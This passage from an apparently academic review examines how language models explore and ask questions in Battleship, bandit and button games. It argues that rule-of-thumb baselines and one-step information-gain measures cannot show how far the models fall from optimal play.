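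The method also nearly eliminated questions whose answers the Captain could already have worked out. Their share fell from 18.5 to 0.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and from 14.6 to 1.2 per cent for GPT-4o. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions even without the method.

Better questions alone hardly improved the play of the two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. They added only 0.021 to 0.026 to the score Grand and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. When programs also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, both above GPT-5's 0.716. Most of the weaker models' loss seems to have come from failing to use the answers, which resembles the high inference losses of low-effort models in the button task. Without an optimum,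 though, the loss from poor questions and the loss from failing to use the answers can't be measured.

A one-question ceiling also ignores how the information will be used. Suppose four boards are equally likely. Boards 1 and 2 both have a ship on square D4, boards 3 and 4 both have one on E7, and each board has one more ship square that no other board shares. A question that separates boards 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 raises the chance of hitting with the next shot from 0.5 to 0.9. A question that separates boards 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 leaves it at 0.5. Both questions provide 0.531 bits, so both would receive a perfect score.

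The ceiling also doesn't cover the order of questions, though a question with a lower gain can make better ones possible later, or how many to ask. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o on their own used nearly all 15, mostly early on. Asking a question doesn't use up a shot, so a player who cared only about the score would lose nothing by using all 15 at well-chosen moments, although Grand and colleagues treat asking fewer as a sign of skill. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions also scored higher.

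Grand and colleagues don't claim that their strategies are optimal overall, and they cite the PSPACE-hardness of planning over beliefs as a reason for looking only one step ahead. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2026) also choose questions by expected information gain and report large improvements in Twenty Questions. They compare their method with other ways of getting questions from a language model, so the results show that it helps but not how close it comes to the best tree of questions.

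### Bandits with a rule of thumb as the reference

Many studies of exploration in language models use bandits. In an early 2024 study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked models to press buttons with different random rewards and showed them the history of earlier presses. Grams and colleagues cite it among studies in which models often struggled to earn high rewards. Such studies usually compare models with an upper-confidence-bound rule or Thompson sampling, although the optimal policy is easy to compute for a few arms and short horizons.

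The optimal value lies between the rule's and the oracle's, so for any learner, averaged over the prior,

$$\text{rule}-\text{learner}\;\le\;\text{value gap}\;\le\;\text{oracle}-\text{learner}.$$

A model that earns less than the rule of thumb falls short of optimal by at least the difference, but one that matches the rule may still be far from optimal. Comparing how often the model and the rule explore is even less informative, because the rule may itself explore too much, as the textbook upper-confidence-bound rule did in the two-treatment trial.

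Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two assistants. The assistants answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. In 30 runs per model, the models tended to settle on one assistant within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. The upper-confidence-bound rule mostly favoured the better assistant. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models do not explore enough.

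That may well be right, but a difference of 0.1 is hard to detect in 50 rounds. A player who gave each assistant 25 questions would find the better one ahead only about three times in four. Any learner will therefore sometimes settle on the wrong assistant, and even a Bayes-optimal player may sensibly stop checking an option that looks worse. A player who stays with the worse assistant throughout loses only five correct answers on average. Computing the optimum for this game takes only 292,825 belief states, far fewer than for a 100-patient trial, and would show how much of the loss was avoidable. In a harder setting with several interacting models, Choi and colleagues found that telling models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing partners at random, which shows that those models had room to improve even without computing the optimum.

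*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on a game in which a player chooses between two planets, X and Y, to find gold. In one condition, X yielded gold 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. Over 100 rounds, the best average totals were 72.7 for DeepSeek, 73.2 for GPT-4.1 and 74.2 for Gemini 2.5, compared with 75 for an oracle that always chooses X. Wang, Ward and Zhang describe the models as rigid and as falling short of the oracle.

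The avoidable part of the shortfall can be calculated by comparison with a learner who knows that one planet gives a reward on 75 per cent of visits and the other on 25 per cent, but not which is which. Each result changes the odds on which planet is better by a factor of three, whichever planet the learner visits, so the best policy is to visit the one that currently looks better. On average, this learner visits the worse planet twice and so loses one reward, for a total of 74.0. If X and Y are equally likely to be the better planet, no learner can average more without a hint about which one it is.

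Gemini 2.5 scored slightly above this limit, but by less than the margin of error of about one reward. The better planet was always X, and the models nearly always started with X, which gave them an advantage. A model's total could therefore reflect good learning or just a tendency to choose X, and telling which would require swapping the planets in half of the runs.

In the study's other condition, both planets gave a reward 25 per cent of the time. At the settings with the least randomness, the models made at least 80 of their 100 visits to one planet in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. This did not lower their expected reward, because every policy averages 25 rewards when the planets are equal, but the same tendency would lower it considerably if the neglected planet were better.

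### Different priors and misread instructions

A language model may look irrational to an experimenter only because its initial expectations about the task differ from the experimenter's.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Models chose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The options were named with random strings, with accurate labels such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or with the same labels but the best and worst swapped. The table gives the regret for choosing clothing to recommend, where 0 means always picking the best option and 1 means always picking the worst. The rewards did not vary from round to round, and the upper-confidence-bound rule, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

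| Model | Accurate names | Random strings | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst option in every round. This could be rational. Suppose an agent trusts the names, tries "Highest" and receives 25. It concludes that the other options give even less and never tries them, so it never finds out that the names are wrong. Its value gap under its own prior is zero, as it was for the AIXI agent that kept taking 0.3 per step. The experiment shows that the models rely heavily on names, so a user with badly named options would get worse results, but it doesn't show that the models explore badly given what they believe.

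The objection that a player may have a hidden prior can be taken too far. Leike and Hutter's result on AIXI means that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so if every possible prior were allowed, a test could almost never show that a player was suboptimal.

Researchers can remove the cues that a prior could draw on. With random strings, two of the three models in the table matched the upper-confidence-bound rule. Akke and colleagues similarly removed cues in stages, giving full chemical names, then only chemical properties, then only abstract categories. On average, the chemical knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments, but the uncertainty ranged from a slight harm to a benefit of more than two batches.

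Researchers can also state the prior, as Guiomar and colleagues mostly did. Their prompt gives the chances of red for the biased button and for the others, but does not say that each button is equally likely to be the biased one. A model might therefore start with a higher probability for A. If that probability were twice that of any other button, the effect would be only slightly larger than that of seeing one extra red light from A, and in a long game the observed lights would soon outweigh it.

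A third reply is to test whether an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other, whatever its prior. Before the first press in the button game, the probability that A is biased is 0.25. The press will change it to 0.375 with probability 0.6 or to 0.0625 with probability 0.4, which still averages 0.25. A Bayesian agent can expect its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average. The average squared change in the probability must also equal the average fall in *p*(1 − *p*), and here both are 0.0234. If the average squared change is larger than this fall, the agent overreacts to evidence, and if it is smaller, the agent underreacts.

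Akke and colleagues applied both tests to beliefs that another language model had extracted from the models' reasoning, and corrected for extraction errors. All the models overreacted to new data. The tests still depend partly on the prior, because the averages come out right only if the agent's prior is about right for the problems it meets. An agent that starts with a confident but false belief will also change its beliefs a lot in a predictable direction, and the models' largest changes did come after the first batch of results. However, the models overreacted even when the prompt contained only abstract categories, where a false belief about chemistry can't be the reason.

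Misread instructions are harder to rule out. In the 15-round game described above, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning raised the possibility that the biased button might favour green, although its prompt said red. The answer in that game would have been A under either reading. A misreading still counts as a loss in practice, because the user gets a wrong answer whatever the cause. The difference between misreading and poor planning matters when a researcher wants to claim that a model can't plan its observations.

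Misreading the game can also make a player look better. In the button game, pressing the button most likely to produce a red light is optimal, but someone who enjoyed seeing red lights or believed that they earned points would do the same. People's low sampling loss therefore doesn't prove that they were seeking information. A version of the game in which chasing red lights lowered the score would settle the matter, but the variants that Guiomar and colleagues computed would not, because the largest penalty among them, 0.23 points, is about a third of the standard error of the human results.
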